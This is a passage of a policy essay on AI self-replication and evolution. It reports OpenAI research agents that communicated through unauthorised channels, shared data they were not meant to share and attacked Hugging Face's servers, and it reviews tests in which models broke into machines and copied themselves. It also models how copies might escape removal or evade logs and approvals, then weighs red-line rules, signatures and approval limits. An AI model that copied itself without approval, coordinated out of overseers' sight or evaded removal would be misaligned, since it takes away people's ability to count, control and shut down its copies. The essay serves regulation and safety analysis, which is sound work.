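A change OpenAI made just before the attack partly tests whether the agents depended on inherited messages. Agents had been leaving notes for one another in the software store since May. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh one, erasing the notes. It restarted the tests the next day, and within about 24 hours agents were communicating again by a different method. They could not have learned this from the erased notes. OpenAI says the research model had been trained while the earlier message board existed, so its weights probably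 preserved the habit.

Training involved something closer to selection, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common. OpenAI found that training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the behaviour grew out of legitimate training in which agents learned to work together through an official tool.

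Some behaviours became more common because they earned rewards, but not through selection among copies. Every attempt contributed to a single set of weights, so no instance of the model left more descendants than another. This is closer to what Rainey calls persistence without descent. If claim 1's definition of selection were widened to include reinforcement learning, most current AI models would meet it, including those that answer questions harmlessly, and the criterion could no longer separate dangerous copying from routine operation.

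Coordination among similar agents is enough to explain how the attack grew. Training had given them a tendency to cooperate, and the board let hundreds of them act on one agent's discovery within hours. Adaptation through inherited differences would have needed successive generations, but most of these agents were already running when the attack began.

### What self-replication tests have found

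OpenAI's software started the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so their large number doesn't show that they could have copied themselves. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested that ability in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They distinguish capability (whether a system can copy itself if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries). Their test measures capability, because they told the agents what to do. They also describe two earlier tests, RepliBench from the UK's AI Security Institute and an experiment by Pan and colleagues.

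| Test | What the system had to do | A main result | What made it easier than real escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench (2025) | Separate parts of replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying weights | In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten tries | It never had to do all the parts in sequence |
| Pan and colleagues (2025) | Copy itself to another machine and start the copy | Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of runs | It already had access to the machine |
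| Air and colleagues (2026) | Break into a machine, then copy itself there and start the copy | Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of the runs it did not refuse | The machine had a simple weakness and no further defences |

Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their success rates. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of its 124 runs and succeeded in nine of the other 47, which is 19% of the runs it attempted but 7% of the total. A model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts still has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 81%, but it was replicating a Qwen model rather than itself, because it had no access to its own weights.

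The rates have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 6% of its runs on the same task. More capable models could score higher still, though a score on an undefended machine doesn't measure how well a model would do on a defended one.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the copy in Finland made one in India. The chain took two hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the start. The researchers had prepared the machines and arranged for each copy to find the next machine.

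At this chain's pace of about 54 minutes per copy, one copy would become 10,000 in about 12 hours if every copy kept making new ones without failing or running out of suitable machines. The Slammer worm could send itself in a single 404-byte packet. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and each copy in this chain needed a machine with an expensive processor. Such models would spread more slowly than a worm and probably be easier to find.

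None of these tests demonstrates evolution. In the chain, each new copy received the same weights and instruction, and there were no rival variants. To test for evolution, researchers would have to let inherited differences arise and record whether some variants left more copies than others. The tests also don't measure whether a population would grow. Even a model that succeeds in 81% of attempts will die out if people remove its copies faster than it makes them.

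### The case that one fix is enough

Defenders of the evolution criterion can fairly reply to the worm examples that one fix can stop every copy of a program that never changes. Within 12 hours, people had found a way to halt the Morris worm, and a simpler one followed that evening. Spafford recounts the opposite case from David Gerrold's novel *When Harlie Was One*, in which noise on a phone line mutates a program called VIRUS, and the program sold to remove it, VACCINE, stops working.

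But a fix has to reach the machines in time. About six months before Slammer appeared, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw the worm used, but at least 75,000 machines still didn't have it. Within an hour of the outbreak, many sites were blocking the worm's traffic. This relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues point out that a quieter worm could have stopped sending copies after ten minutes and stayed on those machines to do harm later.

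Even a correct response to a worm can make it harder to stop. In 1988, some sites disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which made it harder to send them instructions for stopping the worm. Slammer was unusually easy to block because it used a network port that few important services needed. If it had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm.

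An AI system can also vary its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. In the chain that Air and colleagues ran, each of the three target machines had a different weakness, and the copies found and used all three. Repairing one machine's weakness would not have protected the others, even though the copies were identical. A single fix against such copies would have to target something they all need, such as access to powerful processors.

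### The odds of evolutionary rescue

Population geneticists use the term evolutionary rescue for cases in which a shrinking population survives because a better-adapted variant arises in time. A simple model estimates how much heritable variation would help AI copies that people were already removing faster than they multiplied. The probability of rescue is

P = 1 − exp(−N × b/(d − b) × u × (1 − d′/b))

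where

- N is the number of copies at the start, none of them resistant to removal;
- b is the birth rate, the average number of new copies that each copy makes per day;
- d is the removal rate for ordinary copies, which is higher than b;
- u is the chance that a new copy of an ordinary one is resistant;
- d′ is the removal rate for resistant copies, which is lower than b.

Suppose N = 10,000, b = 1.0, d = 1.2 and d′ = 0.8. The ordinary population shrinks at a rate of 0.2 per day, so on average it will make 10,000 × 1.0/0.2 = 50,000 more copies before it dies out. If u is one in 10,000, about five of those copies will be resistant. Each has a 1 − 0.8/1.0 = 20% chance of founding a lasting lineage. In the other 80% of cases, people happen to remove the resistant copy and all its descendants before they become numerous. The expected number of lasting lineages is therefore one. The chance that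 none appears is e⁻¹, or about 37%, so the chance of rescue is about 63%.

The table gives the result for other values of u, and for faster removal of ordinary copies.

| Chance that a new copy is resistant (u) | Rescue if d = 1.2 | Rescue if d = 2 | Rescue if d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 18% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 86% | 39% |

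A small amount of variation can thus decide whether the population survives. The speed of removal can too, because a population that disappears quickly makes fewer copies that could become resistant. If u is one in 10,000, raising d from 1.2 to 5 cuts the chance of rescue from 63% to 5%. Resistance already present at the start is much more dangerous. With 100 resistant copies among the original 10,000, as in the varied population in the security sweeps, the chance that at least one founds a lasting lineage is almost 100%.

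These results assume that the rates stay constant, that there is room for every new copy, and that copies multiply and disappear independently. They also assume that resistant copies reproduce as fast as ordinary ones and always pass on their resistance, and that people don't respond to the resistant variant with a second fix, which they probably would if they noticed it. No one has measured u for AI systems that copy themselves. It would be tiny if changes came only from accidental copying errors, but it could be much larger if agents rewrote their instructions whenever they made a copy.

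The model also assumes that a copy keeps the same tactics for as long as it runs. An AI system that can plan might notice that other copies are disappearing and try something else. Suppose the population has no heritable variation, so u = 0. After ten days, the population has fallen from 10,000 copies to about 1,350. Then one copy works out how to avoid the removal software and tells the rest, as agents told one another about the weakness in Hugging Face's servers. If this lowers the removal rate to 0.8 for all copies, the population will grow back to 10,000 in another ten days. The formula gives a 0% chance of rescue because it covers only resistance that arises when a copy is made.

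Identical copies with a 0% chance of rescue could still do harm before they disappear. At the slowest removal rate in the table, 10,000 identical copies would run for an average total of 50,000 copy-days, about as much as one copy running for 137 years. If people could remove only 0.8 copies for every new one, the identical copies would multiply from the start, even without a resistant variant.

### What is left of the first three claims

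Copying can be dangerous without evolution, so Claim 1 is false as stated. The Slammer worm disrupted flights and cash machines without evolving, and hundreds of agents with almost identical weights attacked a company without any known selection among them. A more plausible, narrower claim is that without heritable variation, a copied program with fixed tactics cannot adapt to a fix that works against it. This applies to most worms, but not to an agent that can change its plans.

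Claim 2, that replication is dangerous when heritable variation and selection are present, also needs a condition about control. In the rescue model, a population can vary and undergo selection and still have only a 0.5% chance of surviving. Its evolution would pose little danger if people removed the population before it did much harm. The danger depends on whether they can remove copies faster than new ones appear, and on what the copies do in the meantime.

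Claim 3, that evolution changes the danger from bounded to adaptive, is the best supported. In the rescue model, increasing u from zero to one in 10,000 raises the chance of survival from 0% to 63% while the copies' other abilities stay the same. But "bounded" is a poor description of identical copies, because a single fix may limit how long a worm lasts but not the damage it does before people install the fix. Evolution also isn't the only source of adaptive danger, since agents can adapt by planning and by sharing what they discover. It adds a route that requires neither intelligence nor communication, which is how Ofria's programs got past his tests.

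## What a ban on evolving AI would have to say

Several groups have drafted red lines, or limits that AI systems must never cross, and self-replication is often among them. The groups differ over whether the violation is the copying itself, the lack of human approval, or a change in what gets copied.

### Red lines on self-replication

In March 2024, scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that AI systems should not "be able to copy or improve" themselves unless people explicitly approve and help. This covers both exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

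This wording focuses on copying and approval. It covers change only if the system improves or its successor is at least about as capable. An evolving population could change without meeting that condition, because the variants that spread aren't always the more capable ones. For example, Tierra's first parasites had 45 instructions and descended from a program of 80. An agent's successor might be worse at most tasks but cheaper to run, and a lawyer could argue that it was neither a copy nor a system of similar abilities.

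The words "be able to" make the rule much stricter than a ban on unapproved copying. The AI safety organisation FAR.AI reads it the same way in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, which describes a prohibition on developing systems that can replicate autonomously. On that reading, Qwen3.6-27B would already be prohibited, because it copied itself through a chain of machines from Canada to India when Air and colleagues told it to. It would remain prohibited even if nobody gave it such an instruction again. An advantage of this rule is that regulators can test for an ability before release. But copying files and starting programs are ordinary tasks for an agent that works with computers, so a developer would find it hard to remove the ability to replicate and keep the agent's other abilities.

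A year later, in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of a Forum council proposed a shorter rule: "AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves." They class this as something a system must not do even at a person's request. Yet they also refer to "unauthorized self-replication", which suggests that permission would make it acceptable. An agent that makes ten copies because its owner told it to would break the first version of the rule but apparently not the second. The council members stress that they are not recommending any of their examples as law.

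The council members suggest that a good red line should be clear, forbid something obviously unacceptable, and apply everywhere. They admit that a rule against defamation has trouble meeting these three tests, but they don't discuss whether a rule against self-replication does too. It has some trouble with the second, because operators routinely copy agents, and a copy isn't more harmful because the agent typed the command. People object to losing the ability to count the copies and shut them down. The council members give this as their reason for the rule but leave it out of the rule's wording.

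The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched during the United Nations General Assembly in 2025, has far more support and much less detail. It asks governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Hendrycks. The organisers give examples of possible red lines on the campaign's website but say that they don't endorse any in particular.

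Two accounts of the self-replication example differ in a way that would matter in court. Fast Company South Africa's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025) describes it as "self-replication without oversight". Blog Watch's *AI red lines* paraphrases it as a ban on systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". A company that has an engineer watch its agents copy themselves has oversight, but it may not have authorised any particular copy. The word "significantly" is also a problem, because if each generation is 1% better than the last, no single step looks significant, but after 100 generations the agents are 2.7 times as good.

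### Older rules that mention evolution

The Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology, faced a similar drafting problem in 1999. Engineers had imagined machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves, and people feared that these replicators might spread out of control. The institute held a workshop in Monterey, California, and then published guidelines. Version 3.7, from 2000, includes the rule "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." The next rule is "Evolution within the context of a self-replicating manufacturing system is discouraged." A later line discourages mutation "outside of sealed laboratory conditions".

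The institute said that replicators "must not" copy themselves in the open, but it only "discouraged" evolution. Its drafters knew that evolving replicators were dangerous, but they didn't conclude that replicators that never changed would be acceptable outdoors. They also let researchers study mutation in a sealed laboratory, and a ban on evolving AI would need the same exemption.

Some of the guidelines explain how to design replicators so that they don't evolve. Any replicator that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it, so that a single copying error turns the whole blueprint into nonsense. If von Neumann's machine encrypted its tape, one altered mark would scramble every instruction. The parent could still make exact copies, but a mutant would almost never work. Other guidelines would make replicators depend on a "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature or on instructions broadcast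 from outside, or would make them stop working on a set date. The institute also wanted replicating systems to leave audit trails.

The guidelines went through several more versions. In 2004, version 4 from the Foresight Institute recast them as scorecards that people in the field could use to rate themselves. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, a draft of version 6, counts replicators that can survive mutation or evolve among the "inherently unsafe" designs. He also argues that manufacturing on this scale is best done without autonomous replicators, because small specialised machines in a factory can do the job, and a machine taken out of that factory is as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. Similarly, operators of AI services already have software that starts as many copies of an agent as they need, so few would lose much if agents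 couldn't start copies themselves.

In their 2004 book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who supported an earlier version of the guidelines, call replicators with heritable variation "units of evolution" and those without it "units of selection". They still expected strict regulation of both kinds. They thought the US Food and Drug Administration would be unlikely to approve for general use a medical nanodevice capable of "replication, evolution, or mutation" inside the body, so replication alone would probably be enough for a refusal.

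Nobody has built a replicator of this kind, so the guidelines have never had a real test. The institute hoped they would work like the US National Institutes of Health's rules on recombinant DNA, which many privately funded laboratories followed voluntarily. But those rules covered experiments that scientists were already doing, and a laboratory that ignored them would have had to justify doing so to the people living nearby.

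The computer scientist Ágoston Eiben and three colleagues considered the same problem for robots in *Robot Evolution* (2021). They pictured robots whose digital plans mutate or recombine, with 3D printers and assembly machines building the offspring. They mainly proposed allowing reproduction only in a central facility, where people could count the robots, limit how many were made each day, and test each one before release. People could also inspect each new plan before the robot was built and destroy any plan that failed a safety test. A "kill switch" would halt evolution by shutting down the facility.

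Eiben and colleagues expected the robots to find ways around such controls. They thought it very unlikely that a robot would learn to reproduce elsewhere, but suggested controlling the supply of an ingredient that every robot needs. They thought it more realistic that robots would evolve to stop sharing data about what they do, and proposed a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box. They also warned that robots might evolve features people find lovable, which could make someone hesitate to use the kill switch.

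A robot needs a factory to reproduce, whereas an AI agent needs only a computer that can run it. A requirement to reproduce only at a central facility is therefore much harder to enforce for software, except for very large models, which need specialised hardware. But inspecting the plan before building the offspring works well for software too. An operator can test an agent's altered files before starting any copy from them, and deleting a file wastes far less than scrapping a robot.

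### The proposals of 2026

Müller and colleagues organise their proposals around the parts of the evolutionary process. The abstract of their PNAS paper, reprinted by The Living Library, recommends measures that "gate replication", treat model variants as "genetic material", and reshape selection so that it works against deception and loss of control. According to The Brighter Side of News, gating replication would require a person to approve an AI system's deployment, including any attempt by the system to host itself. People would control heredity by recording where adapters and merged models came from and reviewing them. Developers would change what selection favours by routinely testing for deception and penalising it. Müller and colleagues also want licensing, staged releases, audits, ways for people to override a system, and more research on how models work internally.

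Although their argument concerns evolution, they don't propose to exempt copying that involves no evolution. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, they want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". In *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), KVAB, the Flemish academy to which Steels belongs, describes evolution in a well-defined sandbox as an interesting way to find better solutions, and says that the self-replication of agents must be under strict and full human control.

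A rule on self-replication would apply to agents that copy themselves, while absolute central control of all reproduction would also apply to a student who downloads an open model. Taken literally, such control would end the release of open models, since nobody can control what happens to a file that anyone may copy. The detailed proposals are milder, because provenance records and reviews for adapters and merges make sense only if people other than the original developer keep making adapters and merges.

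Boudry would also restrict copying, since he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In Quillette, he writes that whether evolving AI becomes dangerous depends on the selection pressures "and on who controls reproduction". People who accept the evolutionary argument therefore have another reason to control copying, because they can't otherwise control which variants multiply.

Rana and Singh propose audit standards that would add an "evolvability risk assessment", based on their five properties, to the checks that companies and regulators already make. They think current frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, don't identify when a system that changes only through developer updates becomes a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection. Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records of instructions, memories, tools, adapters, merges, deployment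 settings and reward models (which score an agent's behaviour during training).

Their conditions for release fall into three groups:

- On copying, an agent must not rent cloud computers by itself or deploy itself without supervision.
- On change, each variant must carry a digital signature, and its operator must be able to revoke it.
- On behaviour, the agent must run in a sandbox, an independent system must log its riskier uses of tools, and it must pass shutdown tests fixed in advance, including in conditions unlike those of its training.

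Rana and Singh call these thresholds, but they don't give a number for any of them or say how many of the five properties would trigger the conditions. The email shop has four. If four are enough, thousands of ordinary businesses would need to comply. If the law requires all five, the shop can let selection run for years as long as a manager starts each batch of copies. Their letter is very short, so they may have left this detail for others to fill in, but a regulator couldn't apply the rule without it.

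### Three rules and five cases

These texts suggest three possible rules, each of which would forbid something different:

- The copying rule: nobody may start a copy of an AI system, or let a program start one, without approval from an accountable operator and from the owner of the machine.
- The change rule: a system that copies itself may not pass on any change that its operator hasn't approved.
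- The containment rule: nobody may run open-ended evolution of AI systems outside a sealed environment.

The copying rule mentions the machine's owner because of the Morris worm. Morris released the worm himself, so a human had approved its copying, but the owners of the computers it ran on had not.

In the table, "fixed worm" means an agent that breaks into computers and starts exact copies of itself there.

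| Case | Copying rule | Change rule | Containment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's fleet of identical copies | Allowed if one approval can cover many copies | Allowed | Allowed |
| A fixed worm | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| An agent that starts altered successors without approval | Banned | Banned | Unclear for many generations |
| A sealed evolutionary search | Allowed once someone approves the run | Allowed if the approval covers all changes in the run | Allowed |
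| Public merging of open models | Allowed, because developers can approve copies on their own machines | Allowed until a merged model copies itself | Possibly banned |

Only the copying rule would stop the worm that copies itself without changing. Boudry's essay in Quillette begins with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water, forgets how to stop it and splits it with an axe, after which both halves keep fetching water. The brooms flood the house, but the change rule would allow them because they never change. A fair reply is that prosecutors could charge the worm's author under ordinary laws against breaking into computers, but this works less well for an agent that legally rents its machines with money it has earned.

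The copying rule depends on what counts as approval. If a person had to approve each copy, a chatbot company couldn't add machines at busy hours. If one approval could last forever and cover everything, the rule would forbid almost nothing. A workable approval would have limits. For example, the email shop's managers might allow up to 2,000 copies of version 14, on the shop's own machines, until Friday. Software could start and stop copies within those limits without further approval, and an inspector could check whether it had exceeded them.

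A sealed search raises the same question for the change rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine made about 80 new agents in a run, so a patient team could have read every change. A search that makes tens of thousands of variants could not continue if each needed its own approval, so people would have to approve the whole run and then review whatever they took out of it.

The containment rule is the closest to claim 4 of the evolution criterion, and its results are the least certain. An agent that starts altered successors would break the rule only if its lineage was open-ended, which nobody can establish from a short record. Public merging might be the clearest violation, since developers keep adding models to Hugging Face, with lineages nearly 40 generations deep. A prosecutor could therefore have a better case against hobbyists who merge models than against an agent spreading across rented servers,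 even though most of the merged models do nothing until a person starts them.

None of the three rules covers the email shop in its original form. The managers approve the copying, the agents don't copy themselves, and the few tricks in their notes fall far short of open-ended evolution. Hendrycks fears this kind of selection, in which businesses keep whichever agents earn the most. To address it, regulators would need something like Müller and colleagues' third proposal, which concerns what selection rewards. They could, for example, make the shop liable for what its agents tell customers, so that dishonest agents cost it money.

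### Detecting copies and detecting selection

An inspector can detect unapproved copying much sooner than selection. A log on the machine can record when and where the first unapproved copy was made, but selection is a trend that takes several generations to distinguish from chance.

In the email shop, ten agents start with a note that gives them a 10% advantage. Suppose luck also affects how many copies each agent leaves, with a variance of about one. A useless note that also starts with ten agents will still have ten on average after n generations, with a standard deviation of √(10n). The useful note will have 10 × 1.1ⁿ on average. That average first exceeds ten by more than two standard deviations after 13 generations, when it is about 35. Even then, an inspector who tracked hundreds of notes would find some useless ones that had done equally well by luck.

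A law that requires evidence of selection will apply late, whereas one triggered by copying would apply from the first generation, before anyone knows whether the copies differ in ways that matter. It would also cover many copies that turn out to be harmless, so approvals need to be easy to get.

The members of the World Economic Forum council distinguish measures before deployment, such as licences, from penalties after a violation, and they doubt that penalties alone are enough when the stakes are high. A fine may deter a company, but it doesn't recall copies that have already spread. The scientists at IDAIS would require developers to demonstrate in advance that their systems won't cross the line. They would also make access to global markets depend on whether a country's rules met a common standard.

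All this assumes that somebody is watching the machine. If an agent copies itself to a stranger's computer and the owner doesn't notice, the first copy goes undetected just as the hundredth would.

### What signatures can prevent

The signatures that Rana and Singh recommend could remove most heritable variation from a company's agents. The approver locks a file's checksum with a secret key. Before starting a copy, the machine recomputes the checksum, and it starts the copy only if the result matches the locked one. Altered versions therefore have no offspring, much as with the Foresight Institute's encrypted blueprint.

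The operator has to decide which files the signature covers. If it covers the weights and instructions but not the notes, the agents in the email shop can evolve as before. If it also covers the notes, an agent can't pass on anything it learns until someone signs a new version. The shop could collect its agents' notes every Friday, have a person read them, and put the useful ones into one signed file. With 1,000 agents writing one note a day, that would be 7,000 notes a week, so another program would probably have to sort them first. Still, every agent would then start from the same file, and no agent's notes could spread merely because that agent had left more copies.

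This arrangement is slower than direct inheritance, and the shop's competitors may not bother with it. It also gives the person who signs a lot of influence, since any bad habit they miss reaches all 1,000 agents at once.

A more serious weakness of signatures is that they do nothing unless the machine checks them, and an agent that has broken into a computer can start its copy without any check. The encrypted blueprint didn't have this weakness, because the nanotechnology device couldn't read a scrambled blueprint anywhere. Signed variants are therefore useful within a company but offer little protection once copies have escaped. A model whose weights stay encrypted until a central server supplies the key for each start would be closer to the blueprint. Stolen files would be useless without a new key, which the company could refuse to supply. An open model can't work this way, since its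 developer has published the weights for anyone to run.

### Models without a single controller

Reviewing every adapter and merge would be a huge job. Laufer and colleagues counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. A reviewer who spent one working day on each would need about 8,500 years. Most of these models will never control an agent, so it would make more sense to review a model only when someone gives it tools and lets it act.

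It would be easier for a website to require records of descent than to require reviews. Hugging Face already lets developers name a model's parent, and it could refuse uploads that don't. But developers would be describing their own work, and the relicensed Gemma models show that they don't always follow the rules that come with a model. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could also upload the model elsewhere or share it privately.

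If a merged model were dangerous, regulators would have trouble deciding whom to hold responsible. The developers of the parent models may not know it exists, and the person who merged them may not have known what the combination could do. Eiben and colleagues faced a similar problem with robots. They wanted an evolving system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who understands how the system works and what its moral and social significance is. Under the copying rule, that person would be the operator who approves the running copies. This seems fairer than blaming everyone who contributed to the model, though it requires operators to know more about their models than many do now.

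### When enforcement selects

Enforcement can favour the copies it fails to catch, and the choice of method affects which ones those are. Suppose regulators enforce a copying ban by sending data centres checksums of banned agents' files. A search for those checksums would find every exact copy but miss any copy with even one altered letter, much as polymorphic viruses avoid a list of known code. By removing only the exact copies, a ban that ignored variation would select for it. Searching for behaviour, such as renting servers and starting programs on them, would avoid this particular mistake.

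Compulsory logs have the same weakness. If regulators inspect only the agents whose logs look suspicious, agents that log less will last longer. Eiben and colleagues' black box is a sensible solution because the recorder is part of the machine and the robot can't control what it records. For software agents, the log should likewise be on a system the agent can't write to.

Human approval can also act as selection. If managers have to approve each new variant, variants that come with a persuasive explanation will be approved more often. Eiben and colleagues' warning about lovable robots also applies to AI agents, which can be charming without looking cute. A reviewer who sees only test results and doesn't hear from the agent would be harder to win over, although tests can be beaten too, as Ofria's programs showed.

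The Foresight Institute worried about how a ban on nanotechnology would select among developers. It wrote that a completely effective ban could in theory avoid the technology's risks, but that a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. That level of compliance would be very good for most laws, but it might not be enough for a ban on self-copying agents, because a single copy that doubled every day would become 10,000 in about two weeks.

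This argument is weaker than it seems, because even if one offender releases an agent, its copies still need machines to run on, and the other 9,999 developers can help remove them. Jacobstein compares the treaty banning biological weapons, which countries violated on a massive scale almost at once, with the one controlling nuclear weapons, which has been partly effective because the raw materials weren't widely available. Large AI models resemble nuclear weapons because they need expensive processors that only a few companies make. Small models are more like biological weapons because they run on ordinary computers.

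The institute also feared that strict rules would drive research underground and put law-abiding countries at a disadvantage, and its workshop didn't endorse any treaty. That objection is strongest against a ban on something useful, such as evolutionary search, because whoever ignored the ban would gain an advantage. Honest competitors would have very little reason to break a ban on agents that copy themselves to other people's computers.

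### A layered rule

A law could combine the three rules, with copying as the trigger and heritable change as the reason for closer control:

1. An AI system may run only on machines whose owners have agreed, under an approval that limits the number of copies, their location and how long they may run.
2. Each copy starts from files signed by an accountable operator.
3. Any change that later copies will inherit needs a new signature, which the operator gives only after testing the changed version.
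4. A sealed evolutionary search may skip the signatures, but nothing may leave it without one.

The best argument for such a law starts with people being able to see copying early. The first layer would stop both the fixed worm and the agent that starts altered successors, without requiring proof that either was evolving. The fourth would protect Tierra, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, if the seal is strong enough for the agents inside. The second and third would reduce variation among approved copies, which matters if some of them later escape. In the rescue model, resistant copies present from the start are far more dangerous than a small chance that one will arise later. A company with one signed version has only one version to fix, but a company whose agents have been inheriting unreviewed notes for a year may already have resistant copies among them.

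The best case against it is that the middle layers would take a lot of work to apply to approved copies and wouldn't stop escaped copies, which are the greatest danger and won't go through review. Reviewers would spend their time on changes that are nearly all harmless, and a tired reviewer will start signing everything. A plain ban on self-replication outside laboratories would have one main term to define, would stop the worm just as well, and wouldn't affect most businesses. The ecosystem scenario could hardly begin if this ban worked, and if it failed, signatures wouldn't help much either, except by making the escaped copies more alike.

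The value of that exception depends on how often agents escape, which nobody knows. A simple ban also leaves the email shop free to breed whatever earns the most, and the layered rule would affect the shop only by making it test and sign its agents' notes. That seems excessive for agents that look up orders, but more reasonable for agents that can move large sums of money or write and run their own programs. Rana and Singh limit their lineage records to "high-impact" systems, presumably for the same reason. But the shop's managers can turn a low-impact agent into a high-impact one in an afternoon by giving it a credit card and a command line, and by then its notes will have a long, unrecorded history.
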